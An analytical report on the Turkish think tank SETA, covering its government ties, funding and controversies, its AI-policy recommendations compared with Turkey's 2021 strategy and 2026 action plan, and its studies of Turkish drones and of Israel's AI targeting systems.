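# The SETA Foundation on AI Strategy, Military AI and Technology Geopolitics

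## What SETA is, who runs it and how independent it is

SETA (Siyaset, Ekonomi ve Toplum Araştırmaları Vakfı, or the Foundation for Political, Economic and Social Research) is a think tank headquartered in Ankara. Its researchers write on politics, foreign policy, security, economics, energy, media and technology. It is close to the Justice and Development Party (AK Party), which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan leads and which has governed Turkey since 2002. SETA's *About Us* page gives its founding year as 2005, though many other accounts give 2006. The page describes the foundation as independent and non-profit, and lists offices in Ankara, Istanbul, Berlin, Brussels and Washington. It no longer lists an office in Cairo, which still existed in 2019.

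Much of SETA's output is short and quick. It publishes in seven formats, from opinion pieces and a question-and-answer series called "5 Questions" to analyses and policy reports. It also owns the periodical brands *Insight Turkey*, *Kriter*, *Politics Today* and *Rouya Turkiyyah*. *Insight Turkey* is the academic one, and SETA DC, the Washington office, lists it among the ways the foundation tries to inform decision-makers in Turkey. Events make up much of the rest of SETA's output. In November 2026, it held panels at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, and a former minister spoke at one of them.

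SETA also publishes on artificial intelligence. Its policy reports include *2025 TechPulse Türkiye*, by Gloria Shkurti Özdemir, Erman Akıllı and Safa Uslu, and its researchers have written on military drones and the technology rivalry between the United States and China. The government policy closest to this work is the National Technology Initiative (Milli Teknoloji Hamlesi), a program to design and make critical technologies in Türkiye.

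### People who went from SETA into the state

İbrahim Kalın founded SETA and directed it from 2005 to 2009, according to *Ibrahim Kalin*, a profile by Georgetown University's Berkley Center. He later served Erdoğan as adviser and spokesman, then became head of MİT, the national intelligence service. He still held that post on October 30, 2026, when *Son dakika... MİT Başkanı Kalın duyurdu* (Alemdar, 2026) reported his remarks about a new system for tracking threats.

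Fahrettin Altun ran SETA's Istanbul office and was the foundation's deputy general coordinator before he became Erdoğan's communications director. The general coordinator manages SETA from day to day. Burhanettin Duran, a professor of international relations, held that post from 2014 to 2024. In October 2018 Erdoğan appointed him to the Presidential Security and Foreign Policy Board, an advisory body, and he held both positions at once for more than five years.

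Erdoğan made Duran deputy foreign minister on May 16, 2024, and SETA named a successor the next day (Daily Sabah, *Türkiye's prominent think tank SETA gets new coordinator*, 2024). In July 2025 Duran replaced Altun, also a former SETA manager, as head of the Directorate of Communications, the presidential office that runs the government's messaging at home and abroad.

Nebi Miş, a political scientist at Sakarya University, succeeded Duran as SETA's general coordinator. He had been the foundation's director of political studies and had once been Duran's student. His SETA staff biography, *Nebi Miş*, lists fields including political institutions, civil-military relations and the Kurdish issue. He was still general coordinator in July 2026, when he opened a conference on Turkey's place in NATO, according to Haberler's *SETA ve MSC ortaklığındaki "Allies in Ankara" programı başladı* (2026). Miş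 also has a column in *Sabah*, a daily of the Turkuvaz media group, which also owns *Daily Sabah*. His column *Büyük Türkiye Mutabakatı'nın stratejik anlamı* (2026) starts from Erdoğan's call to keep the "home front" firm.

Ahmet Davutoğlu may also have chaired SETA before he became foreign minister and then prime minister. Deputies of Germany's Left Party called him a former chairman in parliamentary questions in 2019, but the German government did not address this in its reply. The government confirmed that Altun and Kalın had worked at SETA and said it knew of no connection between SETA and MİT. Kalın was a presidential adviser at the time and had not yet become head of MİT.

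Some of SETA's cooperation with the state is institutional and open. According to SETA DC's *Allies in Ankara* (2026), SETA organized the July 2026 NATO conference with the Munich Security Conference and the Directorate of Communications, by then Duran's office. In October 2026 SETA gathered Balkan think tanks in Sofia with support from a state body, the Presidency for Turks Abroad and Related Communities, according to Haberler's *SETA'nın düzenlediği 6. Balkan Düşünce Kuruluşları Toplantısı Sofya'da başladı* (2026). SETA's Washington coordinator, Kadir Üstün, also moderated a panel on the Iran war at the directorate's own communications summit in 2026. The Directorate of Communications' *"Strategic Implications of the Iran War" panel held at STRATCOM Summit* (2026) lists among the speakers the vice president of the National Intelligence Academy and analysts from the International Crisis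 Group and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Foreign institutions with no stake in the AK Party evidently treat SETA as a normal partner for such events.

### The money

The introductory page on SETA's website names no donors or board members. The best-known statement about its finances is in the German federal government's November 2019 answer to questions from the Left Party, *Beziehungen der SETA-Stiftung zur türkischen Regierung* ("Relations of the SETA Foundation with the Turkish Government"). The German government described SETA as a non-state think tank with a reputation for closeness to the Turkish government, and wrote that the Albayrak family finances it "maßgeblich" ("substantially").

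That adverb can mean anything from "to a significant degree" to "decisively", and news outlets have interpreted it differently. *Erdogan's AKP basks in glow of loyal think tank* (2019), from Germany's international public broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), refers to significant financing. *Albayrak family financing pro-government think tank*, from the Turkish news site Duvar English, uses the stronger sense, with "mainly" in the text. The milder reading is safer because the German government gave no sum, period or source for its information. SETA declined to comment to DW on its funding.

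Sadık Albayrak is an old friend of Erdoğan's. His son Berat married Erdoğan's daughter and was finance minister when the German reply came out. Berat's brother Serhat chaired SETA and, Duvar English noted, also sat on the board of Turkuvaz. He was still SETA's chairman in May 2024, when he appointed Miş, and there seems to be no record of a later change of chair. The same family therefore had a role in both the think tank and the newspapers that print its staff's columns, which is a good reason not to treat praise for SETA in *Sabah* or *Daily Sabah* as independent confirmation.

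SETA has also received public money, directly or through tax relief. Utku Çakırözer, a member of parliament for the opposition Republican People's Party (CHP), told DW that the Turkish government declared SETA a tax-exempt nonprofit in 2013. SETA's *Abdulkadir Çay* describes an internal restructuring that same year, in which the board appointed the foundation's first general manager. When asked about SETA's *European Islamophobia Report 2018*, the German government confirmed a grant under an EU program for civil-society dialogue with Turkey and saw no reason to doubt that the award had followed the rules. Sevim Dağdelen, a Left Party deputy, put the EU's share in a SETA project at 127,000 euros in a question printed in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/136*. When the CHP and the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party asked the Turkish parliament to investigate SETA's activities and funding,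 the AK Party and its nationalist ally voted the motion down.

Accounts are available only for SETA's Washington office, because American law requires tax-exempt organizations to file a yearly return. ProPublica's *Seta Foundation* collects the figures, which show that revenue rose from $423,978 in 2011 to $880,994 in 2022 and totaled about $8.1 million over the twelve years. Contributions made up at least 96 percent of revenue every year and all of it in 2022, but the published figures do not identify the contributors. Duran and Çay both sat on the Washington board, unpaid, so the office was hardly separate from Ankara. Lucidodata's *The SETA Foundation* summarizes a more recent return, which shows revenue of around $1 million. Civic Intelligence summarizes a return that Üstün signed in June 2025, in which the office reported that it had prepared no audited financial statements and made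 no governance or financial documents available to the public.

None of this shows SETA's total budget. No comparable accounts for the Ankara headquarters appear to be public, and its finances can't be inferred from the Washington returns.

### How academics have classified it

The fullest academic treatment of SETA is *The Uniformization of Think Tanks in Turkey*, a single case study by two Turkish scholars, Gürpinar and Aydin, published in *SAGE Open* in 2022. They classified SETA using categories from the existing literature on think tanks, such as university-like research institutes and bodies that advocate a cause or serve a party. They concluded that SETA is an advocacy think tank with a party affiliation, aligned with the AK Party since its foundation.

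They say SETA helps design AK Party policy, supplies people to the bureaucracy, and conducts public diplomacy that makes the policies look legitimate to the public. The careers of Kalın, Altun and Duran support the claim about the bureaucracy. The claim about policy design is much harder to establish, because a think tank that agrees with a government will often recommend what the government was going to do anyway.

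Gürpinar and Aydin also argue that SETA's dominance shows that Turkey's think tank field has lost its pluralism, and that this reflects a deliberate preference for monopoly. An international survey counted 48 think tanks in Turkey in 2019, and SETA stood far above the others. They explain this with the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea of the "total state", which absorbs areas of life that society used to run for itself. In their account, the state of emergency after 2016 and the constitutional amendments of 2017 left think tanks and other civil organizations less room to work. They may well be right about Turkey, but SETA's lead alone is weak evidence of a planned monopoly, since rich patrons and good access to ministers could produce the same lead.

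A thesis in Marmara University's repository, *The influence of SETA's intellectual position in legitimizing the JDP's heritage restoration*, examines SETA's role in Turkey's Middle East policy during the 2010s. ("JDP" is another abbreviation for the AK Party.) It uses the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concepts of cultural capital (roughly, the authority that comes from recognized learning) and symbolic power (roughly, the ability to make one view of the world seem natural). On this reading, SETA lends the government the standing of scholarship. The thesis draws on SETA's reports and other published documents, and concludes that think tanks are not independent actors in the policies they contribute to.

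The thesis credits SETA both with influence in the making of foreign policy and with legitimizing what the government does, but these two claims need different evidence. SETA's publications are enough to show that it justified a policy, but to show that it shaped one, a researcher would have to find the advice, date it before the decision, and rule out that the ministry already had the same idea.

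### The 2019 report on journalists

SETA became widely known outside Turkey through a 202-page report, released in early July 2019, on the Turkish-language services of foreign media, including the BBC, DW, Voice of America and Euronews. Even its title was contentious. One translation is "International Media Outlets' Extensions in Turkey", but DW translated the word for "Extensions" as "long arm".

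The report went through the outlets one at a time and named their Turkish journalists. According to Duvar English, it listed their previous jobs and social media posts, described the content of their stories and how much engagement they drew online, and argued that their coverage was one-sided and unfair to the government. DW, itself a party to the dispute, counted about 30 pages on itself and 15 of its journalists. It complained that the report contained false or fudged biographical details and treated a single tweet reflecting an opposition party's view as evidence that the journalist and the party were in league.

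Journalists' associations and unions called the report a blacklist. One association filed a criminal complaint and said the report had made targets of 143 journalists. The BBC rejected the report's allegations and called the blacklisting of journalists completely unacceptable. Critics were less worried that SETA had judged the coverage biased than that an institution with ties to the presidency had compiled journalists' names and career histories in one document.

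The Left Party deputies cited a 666-page study that SETA had published in March 2019 on the Kurdish armed group PKK in Europe. It named politicians, academics and artists as PKK supporters. The deputies wrote that Danish intelligence had telephoned about 100 people in Denmark to warn them that they were named in the study, and that SETA later removed 35 names. Their source for the removal was a news agency sympathetic to the PKK, so that detail needs some caution. When asked whether SETA's accusations had led to criminal investigations, the German government replied that it knew of none by German authorities and had no information of its own about Turkish ones.

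Duran (2019) responded within days in *On the criticism of SETA's media report*. He called the report a scientific study based on open sources and said it used only what the journalists had made public themselves. He wrote that it accused nobody and that calling it a blacklist was unjust and malicious. He argued that SETA's interest in international media was only natural, since American think tanks had studied manipulation by Russian news organizations. He also said that SETA had published 532 books, reports and analyses on other subjects, and that its staff had received death threats.

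Duran's best argument is the comparison with American research on Russian media, because foreign state broadcasters are a legitimate subject and some of the outlets in the report do belong to states. His point about open sources is weaker. It answers a complaint about privacy, but the critics' main complaint was about exposure, because facts that are harmless when scattered can become dangerous once someone compiles them under a heading that suggests foreign control. He also claimed that the report accused nobody, but he ended the same article by writing that some of the outlets gave a "single-minded picture of Turkey" and broke their own ethical guidelines. Duran was on the president's advisory board when he wrote the article, which appeared in *Daily Sabah*.

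In June 2021 Turkish media reported that SETA had dismissed about twenty people and that others had resigned, amid a rift between people close to Duran and people close to Altun. Later accounts attributed SETA's media report to a more hawkish group that was outside Duran's team and subsequently left. If so, SETA was less united than its critics assumed, and Duran had publicly defended work his team had not produced.

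### Three questions about independence

SETA's independence is easier to assess as three separate questions: who pays for it, who moves from it into office, and whether its research ever contradicts the government. In 2019, both sides treated independence as a single quality that SETA either had or lacked. The critics cited the Albayraks' money, the officials' careers and the content of the report, and Duran replied by citing the number of publications and using the word "scientific".

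One credible statement describes funding from a family close to the president but gives no amount, and SETA has not said who funds it. A complete list of donors would identify them but would not show what, if anything, they ask for in return.

The careers of SETA's staff are much better documented. Their moves into government are weak evidence against SETA's independence, because think tanks everywhere send people into government, as SETA's defenders usually point out, and a president may hire researchers because they already agree with him. Duran's double role is stronger evidence, because from 2018 to 2024 he managed SETA while advising the president on foreign policy, a subject SETA published on.

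Determining whether SETA's researchers ever contradict the government requires comparing their work with official policy at the date of publication, because information about funding and careers can't settle it. A finding that an official program has missed its targets would count as dissent, as would a recommendation that ministers had turned down. Advice to do more of what a ministry is already doing should not count, and it is also poor evidence of influence. Criticism of technology policy would be weaker evidence of SETA's freedom than criticism of, say, the president's policy toward the press, because a researcher can point to a shortage of chips or engineers without challenging the president on anything he cares deeply about.

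## SETA's work on Turkey's national AI strategy, and what became of its advice

SETA mildly criticized the government's first AI strategy, which covered 2021 to 2025 and appeared in the Official Gazette on August 20, 2021. Shkurti Özdemir (2021) responded later that month in *Turkey's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. She was a researcher in SETA's foreign policy directorate and was writing a doctoral thesis on military AI in the United States and China.

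Most of her paper explains what AI is and why Turkey needed a strategy for it, at a time when about 50 countries already had one. Her main argument is that the countries that adopt AI first will set technical standards that latecomers will find hard to change. She argues that the leaders can then use other states' dependence on those standards to make them change their foreign policy. For this argument she drew on two analysts at the European Council on Foreign Relations, who had written about Europe's position.

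The government wanted AI to contribute 5 percent of GDP by 2025 and Turkey to rank among the top 20 countries in international AI indices. It set six priorities, 24 objectives and 119 measures. These figures in Shkurti Özdemir's paper match the Presidential Digital Transformation Office's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), but she got two other targets slightly wrong. She gave one as 50,000 new jobs, but the strategy aimed to raise total AI employment to 50,000. She gave the other as 10,000 postgraduate students, but the strategy aimed for 10,000 people with graduate-level diplomas, which is harder to achieve. SETA's *Turkey's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a question-and-answer explainer with the same title, lists further targets, such as giving AI 15 percent of national R&D spending, and contains no criticism.

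In her first criticism, Shkurti Özdemir argued that Turkey's budget for AI research should grow in line with global AI funding, which the government itself expected to double within four years. She gave no figure for current spending, so it's hard to tell how large an increase she wanted.

Her second criticism was that the strategy dealt mainly with society and the economy, while the leading AI powers were concentrating on military uses. Turkey's drones had given it an advantage in Syria, and she thought it could keep that advantage only by building AI into its military strategy as soon as possible. She also expected military AI to reduce Turkey's dependence on American equipment such as the F-35 fighter. The official strategy did have this gap, but pointing it out hardly challenged President Erdoğan, who, as she noted, had already said that Turkey would be among the pioneers of AI-controlled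 warplanes.

### The TechPulse survey

SETA returned to the subject in a much larger report, *2025 TechPulse Türkiye* (Shkurti Özdemir, Akıllı and Uslu, 2025), which reviewed Turkish technology in 2024 and proposed priorities for 2025. Uslu worked until 2024 at the Digital Transformation Office, one of the two state bodies that wrote the 2021 strategy.

Much of the report rests on an online survey, which 90 people answered between December 9 and 12, 2024. They were 23 academics, 23 public officials, 22 students or young people and 22 private-sector employees. Miş calls it a "wide-ranging national survey" in the foreword, but the report's description of its method doesn't explain how the researchers found or chose the respondents. Even a random sample of 90 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and groups of 22 or 23 would have a margin of about 20. If the researchers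 mainly asked people they could easily reach, the results could be further off, in an unknown direction.

Respondents were fairly happy with the government's technology policies, which 49 rated good, 7 very good and 28 fair. Academics and officials gave the highest ratings. Shkurti Özdemir and colleagues attribute this to these respondents' direct involvement in research and policymaking. That involvement is also a reason to discount the officials' answers, since they were rating their own or their colleagues' work.

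At least one of the survey's results is inconsistent. The reported share of respondents who see Turkey as an important technological actor in the world is 58 percent. But the figures for the four groups, 74 percent of academics, 65 percent of officials and 55 percent of each of the other two, give about 62 percent overall.

The survey asked which fields had been successes in 2024 and which needed more attention. AI received 18 mentions as a success and 72 as a priority for investment. 5G mobile networks received 9 and 36 respectively, while defense technology received 86 mentions as a success. More than three years into Turkey's national AI strategy, four out of five respondents did not count AI among the country's successes.

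Shkurti Özdemir and colleagues interpret this as growing awareness of AI's potential, though a less friendly reader would see a poor result. Their conclusion even lists AI and 5G among the fields where Turkey has made significant progress. But neither the summary nor the conclusion covers Turkey's progress toward the targets of the 2021 strategy, which were due the year the report came out. The report was SETA's best opportunity to check an official program against its own targets.

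### An AI Directorate and an AI Safety Institute

The summary of TechPulse contains ten recommendations. Six are so general that almost any government would agree with them: more R&D funding, better digital infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity, more AI in public services, a skilled workforce that stays in the country, and public awareness campaigns. Shkurti Özdemir and colleagues also want the state to plan technology across sectors, promote Turkish software, and deepen technology partnerships, especially with the Turkic states. In the survey, 10 percent of respondents, or about nine people, named the Turkic states as key partners.

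The remaining recommendation is to create two institutions. An AI Directorate, modelled on the state's existing cybersecurity directorate, would coordinate AI policy across sectors and oversee regulation and implementation. An AI Safety Institute would do ethical, technical and risk-focused research. The Turkish version of the summary says the institute should be independent, a condition missing from the English version.

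Their case for the institute is as much diplomatic as technical. The United States, Britain, Japan and others had already founded similar bodies. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together, and that November an international network of such institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The authors argue that Turkey needs its own institute to help shape international standards. They say much less about what it would test, or why foreign AI companies would give it access to their models.

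The conclusion expands the list to fourteen recommendations. One is to create a body linking the government with technology companies, inspired by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Another is to make new data centers in Turkey a top priority. By then Uslu was working in business development for a cloud company, according to his biography in the report. His industry stood to gain from the advice, though many people outside it also want data kept in the country.

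### The case for an AI law

Ergül (2025) made the legal case for regulation in *Türkiye'nin Yapay Zeka Hukuku* ("Turkey's AI Law"), an analysis SETA published in February 2025. According to its imprint, the opinions are the author's own and may not reflect SETA's publishing policy, so the advice is the author's more than the foundation's.

Ergül wants a comprehensive AI law. International bodies and companies had mostly relied on ethical guidelines, which carry no penalties, and he argues that these can't deal with serious human rights violations. Existing law on personal data and intellectual property covers only some of the problems. He compares legislating on AI to trying to change the tire of a moving car.

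He starts from two principles. The first is that the law should regulate AI systems, meaning particular applications, rather than AI in general. Both the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI do this. The second is that the law should balance opportunity against risk, because too much regulation harms innovation and too little harms safety. He also wants the drafters to consider a right to reliable information technology, which he traces to a German federal court. He thinks predictable rules would reassure investors.

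His list of dangers is longer and darker than any in TechPulse's summary or conclusion. It includes threats to basic rights, damage to the rule of law and even the disappearance of the democratic constitutional state. He applies these concerns to the public sector as well as to companies. He also describes a general consensus in Turkey that AI needs legal regulation, so he was not pressing an unwilling government. The official initiatives he discusses include parliament's AI inquiry commission, a planned expert commission at the Justice Ministry, and the judicial reform strategy for 2025–2029.

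### The 2026 action plan

The *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, the AI action plan of the Ministry of Industry and Technology (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı), succeeded the 2021 strategy in June 2026. It runs to 2030 and has four pillars, each with four actions. The pillars' names translate roughly as "Notice" (awareness, skills, data and rules), "Benefit" (computing infrastructure and the use of AI in government and industry), "Produce" (financing, Turkish AI models and robotics) and "Govern" (foreign investment, diplomacy and safety).

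The ministry wants to attract at least $10 billion of mostly private investment and reach 1 gigawatt of data center capacity. It plans to train 10,000 advanced AI specialists and 100,000 "application professionals", people who can use AI in fields such as law, medicine or farming. It also promises startups, researchers and others access to 10 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one AI processor running for an hour). About 1,140 processors running around the clock would supply that, a tiny fraction of the number a gigawatt could power.

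A National AI Board, chaired by the president, will set priorities, direct large investments and settle disputes between agencies. A program office at the ministry will track progress. An ethics board will publish guidance but have no power to punish, since binding supervision stays with each sector's regulators. The Cybersecurity Directorate and the AI institute of TÜBİTAK, the state's scientific research council, will coordinate technical safety assessments.

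The ministry has promised a public progress report within twelve months of publication, with some independent assessment by academics or an international organization. Its review of the previous strategy, at the end of the plan, is less rigorous. It mentions new AI lessons in schools and support for more than 100 AI projects in three years, but gives no figure for AI's share of GDP or for AI employment.

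### Testing for influence

The official accounts of how the two documents came about don't credit SETA. The Presidential Digital Transformation Office's summary of the 2021 strategy describes interviews with public institutions, universities, companies, NGOs and international organizations, but names none of them. SETA didn't claim any part in the strategy either, and its explainer lists only the office and the ministry as authors. Shkurti Özdemir's paper came out after the strategy, so it can't have influenced it. She had written an earlier SETA analysis of AI, but it was about the military, a subject she found missing from the strategy.

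In the preface to the 2026 plan, the minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, gives a more detailed list of sources: the 2021 strategy, the action plan for 2024–2025, the report of parliament's inquiry commission, and a policy document by the president's science and technology council. The ministry also held workshops with nearly 500 professionals and received more than 2,200 proposals from the public. Kacır names no think tank. SETA's ideas could still have reached the ministry through the workshops or the commission's report, but the preface doesn't identify individual contributors.

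TechPulse came out before the 2026 plan, and much of its advice matches what the government then did. But in many cases the government had already announced the same aim in 2021.

| Advice from Shkurti Özdemir and colleagues, 2025 | Government's aim in 2021 | Government's plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up more AI-focused venture capital funds | Give priority to AI-focused venture capital funds | A growth fund of 15 billion lira to help at least 20 AI startups expand |
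| Have the public sector use more Turkish software | Favor Turkish AI applications in public procurement | Make the state the first customer for Turkish AI products |
| Use more AI in public services | Build a shared AI platform for public institutions | Add AI to the e-government portal and run pilots across agencies |
| Train skilled workers and reduce the brain drain | Train AI experts and open new university programs | Train 110,000 people, and offer scholarships that require graduates to work in Turkey |

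In these four cases the simplest explanation is that the government carried on with its own policy and SETA recommended that it do so.

The AI Directorate is a better test because it was a specific proposal, and the government adopted at most part of it. The ministry now has a General Directorate of National Technology and AI, but in 2021 it already had a General Directorate of National Technology, with a department for digital technologies. The powers that SETA wanted to put in one place are also spread over several bodies. The president's board coordinates, the program office monitors, sector regulators enforce the rules, and a separate unit at the Cybersecurity Directorate deals with AI in the public sector.

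The ministry departed further from SETA's advice on the safety institute. It decided to strengthen testing inside TÜBİTAK's existing AI institute rather than create a new, independent body. The testers will check "high-impact" systems for security, robustness, bias and other qualities before launch and again after major updates. The ministry defines high impact by use, such as in health care, hiring, credit or policing, whereas the foreign institutes SETA had pointed to assess the most advanced models. The ministry does plan to contribute to the global AI safety network, as SETA had urged. Here too the government had made a start in 2021, when it planned AI laboratories at the same TÜBİTAK institute and a trial of a "Trustworthy AI Seal".

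Ergül's analysis came closer to what the ministry plans. The ministry promises a general AI law, with graduated duties that take account of the EU's risk-based approach, and it shares his concern about slowing innovation. The law would be less detailed than the one he wanted, setting out principles and responsibilities and leaving the details to secondary regulation. The overlap could easily have arisen without his influence, since he and the ministry were both looking at the EU's AI Act and, by his own account, the state was moving toward a law before he wrote.

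Five years later, the government has also partly addressed Shkurti Özdemir's two criticisms from 2021. She had asked for a bigger state budget. The government plans a research fund of at least 10 billion lira, but expects companies to provide most of the headline investment. She also wanted AI in the country's military strategy. Defense is now one of four sectors that will get their own AI roadmaps, but much of the emphasis is on using the defense industry's experience to make Turkish robotics competitive.

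Agreement alone is poor evidence that SETA influenced AI policy, just as it is for foreign policy. SETA and the government can copy the same foreign model, and advice such as "invest more in R&D" fits almost any technology ministry's plan. An unusual proposal that appeared in a SETA report and later, in nearly the same form, in a government decision would be much stronger evidence. The two institutions SETA proposed came closest to this, but the government built something different.

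SETA could also have had influence in private. The Directorate of Communications, under SETA's former coordinator Duran, shares responsibility for the plan's action on AI safety, which also covers deepfakes and disinformation. That gives SETA an obvious contact, but it doesn't show that anyone used the connection or that SETA's advice changed a decision.

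## SETA's work on drones and military AI

In 2020, SETA published Sibel Düz's *The Ascension of Turkey as a Drone Power*, a study of the drones that had given Turkey its advantage in Syria. Düz (2020) argued that Turkey became a leading drone maker because other countries wouldn't sell it what it needed. A year later, SETA criticized Turkey's AI strategy for leaving out the military. Düz joined SETA as a research assistant in 2014 and later coordinated its Terrorism Analysis Platform, a database that covers Turkish drone strikes on the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

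### Düz's studies of Turkish drones

In December 2008 Turkey asked to buy four Predator and six Reaper drones from the United States to use against the PKK. President Obama told Erdoğan in 2010 that Turkey's diplomacy over Iran's nuclear program made congressional approval harder. Turkey had also ordered ten unarmed Herons from Israel, but technical problems and then a diplomatic rupture delayed them. A Turkish defense minister later claimed that Israel had deliberately sold defective aircraft.

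The dates in the study only partly fit this explanation. Turkey began work on its ANKA drone in 2004 and on the Bayraktar TB2 in 2007, before it made the request to Washington. The American refusal may have added urgency, but it can't have started the program. Düz also cites the American arms embargo of 1975–1978, which fits the dates better.

Her main example of the drones' military value is Turkey's operation in the Syrian province of Idlib in early 2020, which followed an attack that killed 33 Turkish soldiers. Turkish forces jammed Syrian air-defense radars with the ground-based KORAL system. TB2 and ANKA-S drones found targets, sent images and coordinates to artillery and aircraft, and carried out strikes themselves.

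Much of her evidence for the operation's success comes from sources with a stake in it. The list of Syrian losses, which includes 156 tanks and eight air-defense systems, comes from a newspaper report of remarks by Erdoğan. The claim that the TB2 made 80 percent of all flights comes from a documentary by Baykar, the drone's manufacturer. She did criticize the chain of command, which she thought could lead to poor coordination. The air force mainly operated the ANKA-S, while the land forces and the intelligence agency controlled the TB2.

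Düz argued that better sensors reduce civilian casualties by allowing clear identification of targets. She cited a report by the state broadcaster TRT for this, without giving a casualty count. As an example of precision, she described the killing of İsmail Özden, a senior PKK leader, in the Iraqi district of Sinjar in August 2018. The intelligence agency tracked him, and F-16s and TB2s then destroyed his convoy, but Düz did not mention who else was in it.

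*Remote Control: Aerial Elimination of the PKK's Terrorist Leaders and Operatives*, another of her reports, also covers such killings. In *The Role and Effects of UAVs in the Fight against Terrorism*, Düz and Üzen (2023) used SETA's database and Turkey's Enemy Killed in Action Dataset to examine how drones had affected the PKK's structure, command, resources and tactics. Data like this can help show whether the PKK lost commanders, but it is much less useful for counting civilian deaths, because somebody has already classified everyone on a list of enemy dead as an enemy.

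*Unpacking the Debate on Turkish Drones* (Düz, 2021) argues that success in combat multiplied demand for Turkish drones, and that selling them builds lasting military and political ties with the buyers. It draws on interviews with experts. The copyright page gives 2021, but the report covers fighting in Ukraine in March 2022, so it must have come out later.

She opens by claiming that Turkish drones have made advanced air defenses look archaic and that many military analysts still refuse to admit it. One of her interviewees, Feridun Taşdan, a professor at Western Illinois University, was more cautious. He told her that sending drones alone over Idlib would have been very risky without electronic warfare support. Agil Rustamzade, a military expert from Azerbaijan, said drones had destroyed 63 percent of the Armenian units' military assets in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Düz notes that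 this figure is an estimate, and it comes from the winning side.

Critics of Turkey's drone exports worry more about where the drones end up. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) warns that sales could escalate conflicts and damage Turkey's reputation. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists Ethiopia, Libya and the border between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan among the places where the use of Turkish drones has been controversial. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that it is not enough for the government to dismiss such criticism, and that Turkey should be more open about its sales and adopt a national code of conduct for them.

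Düz agrees that clear export controls are needed, but she means international ones, and she regards the spread of drones as unavoidable. Turkey could publish its sales or adopt a code immediately, whereas an international rule would require nothing of Turkey until other exporters agreed.

### TechPulse on the defense industry

The defense chapter of TechPulse is as admiring as Düz's studies. Shkurti Özdemir and colleagues cite arms-trade figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Turkey's share of world arms exports rose from 0.8 percent in 2015–2019 to 1.7 percent in 2020–2024, which made it the 11th-largest supplier. Over the same period, its share of world imports fell from 1.7 to 1.1 percent.

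These figures are good evidence that the arms industry has grown, and they come from an institute with no stake in its success. But they cover arms in general, so they don't show how much of the growth came from drones, let alone AI. The chapter relies heavily on TRT, the state news agency Anadolu and the manufacturers for information about individual weapons.

Some of these weapons do use AI. The Kızılelma, a jet-powered combat drone, is due to take voice commands through a Turkish language model. An imaging system for Baykar's drones has 14 cameras and can map about 4,000 square kilometers a day in enough detail to pick out individual people. AI software can then search the images. The chapter presents both as gains in efficiency. It does not discuss civilian casualties, the laws of war or who would authorize an attack.

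### *Deadly Algorithms*

All of those subjects are central to SETA's report on Israel. The Turkish original, *Ölümcül Algoritmalar* (Düz and Koçakoğlu, 2024), came out in November 2024, and the English version, *Deadly Algorithms* (Düz and Koçakoğlu, 2025), followed in February 2025. Muhammed Sefa Koçakoğlu is an electrical engineer who studied military electronics.

Much of it is a catalog of Israeli equipment, from the Iron Dome air-defense system to tanks and rifle sights. The most serious allegations concern two programs that suggest targets. The first, Habsora ("the Gospel"), followed Israel's 2019 announcement of a targeting directorate. In earlier conflicts, the air force could run out of known targets after a few weeks of bombing, so hundreds of soldiers and analysts built a database from satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and social media. Habsora, reportedly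 first used in 2021, processes data of this kind to propose targets faster than human analysts can.

The second program, Lavender, marks people. Düz and Koçakoğlu describe its use after October 7, 2023 in four steps:

1. Lavender identified people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including those of low rank. By the end of March 2024 it had marked about 37,000.
2. Other software linked them to their family homes. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person arrived home.
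3. The army chose a weapon, which for these targets was usually an unguided bomb.
4. The army accepted a fixed number of civilian deaths per target, generally up to 20 and in some cases 100, without weighing each case.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a few hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that 90 percent were correct. The army then stopped requiring officers to examine the data behind each choice, and approval took about 20 seconds. If the sample's 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

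Nearly all of this comes from the press. The main source is an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Officers who describe misconduct in their own army are better witnesses than an enemy government would be, but outsiders can't easily check what they said. Düz and Koçakoğlu worked from open sources and added no testimony of their own.

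The Israeli military has disputed the officers' account. On its website, it described a system that makes recommendations to an intelligence officer, with the aim that the machine's recommendation fully match a human's identification. It also said that harm to uninvolved people was minimal. A spokesperson later denied that any "kill list" existed. Düz and Koçakoğlu report these replies but side with the officers. They also present the website statement as about Lavender, although it calls the system "Annunciation", a translation of Habsora.

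One of their examples has worse problems. They write that an attack on a UN school in the Nuseirat refugee camp on July 7, 2024 killed 23 people, and that Israel said it had killed eight Hamas members. The article they cite for the death toll is dated July 16, but their source for the eight Hamas members is dated June 7, a month before the supposed attack. They seem to have merged several strikes. They cite the *+972* investigation for Lavender's role, but it came out three months before the July attack and so can't have covered it. SETA's *Gaza as a testing ground*, a summary that *Daily Sabah* ran in July 2025, repeats the example.

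The report also exaggerates how autonomous the programs are. In the executive summary, Düz and Koçakoğlu write that Habsora and Lavender carry out both targeting and strikes autonomously. In the body, however, they classify the programs as decision support and describe officers approving targets and the air force bombing them. It is still alarming that, according to the officers' testimony, people had nearly stopped checking the programs' suggestions.

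### The legal argument

In their legal case, Düz and Koçakoğlu argue that Israel systematically breaks two rules of international humanitarian law. The first, distinction, requires an attacker to tell civilians from military targets. The second, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

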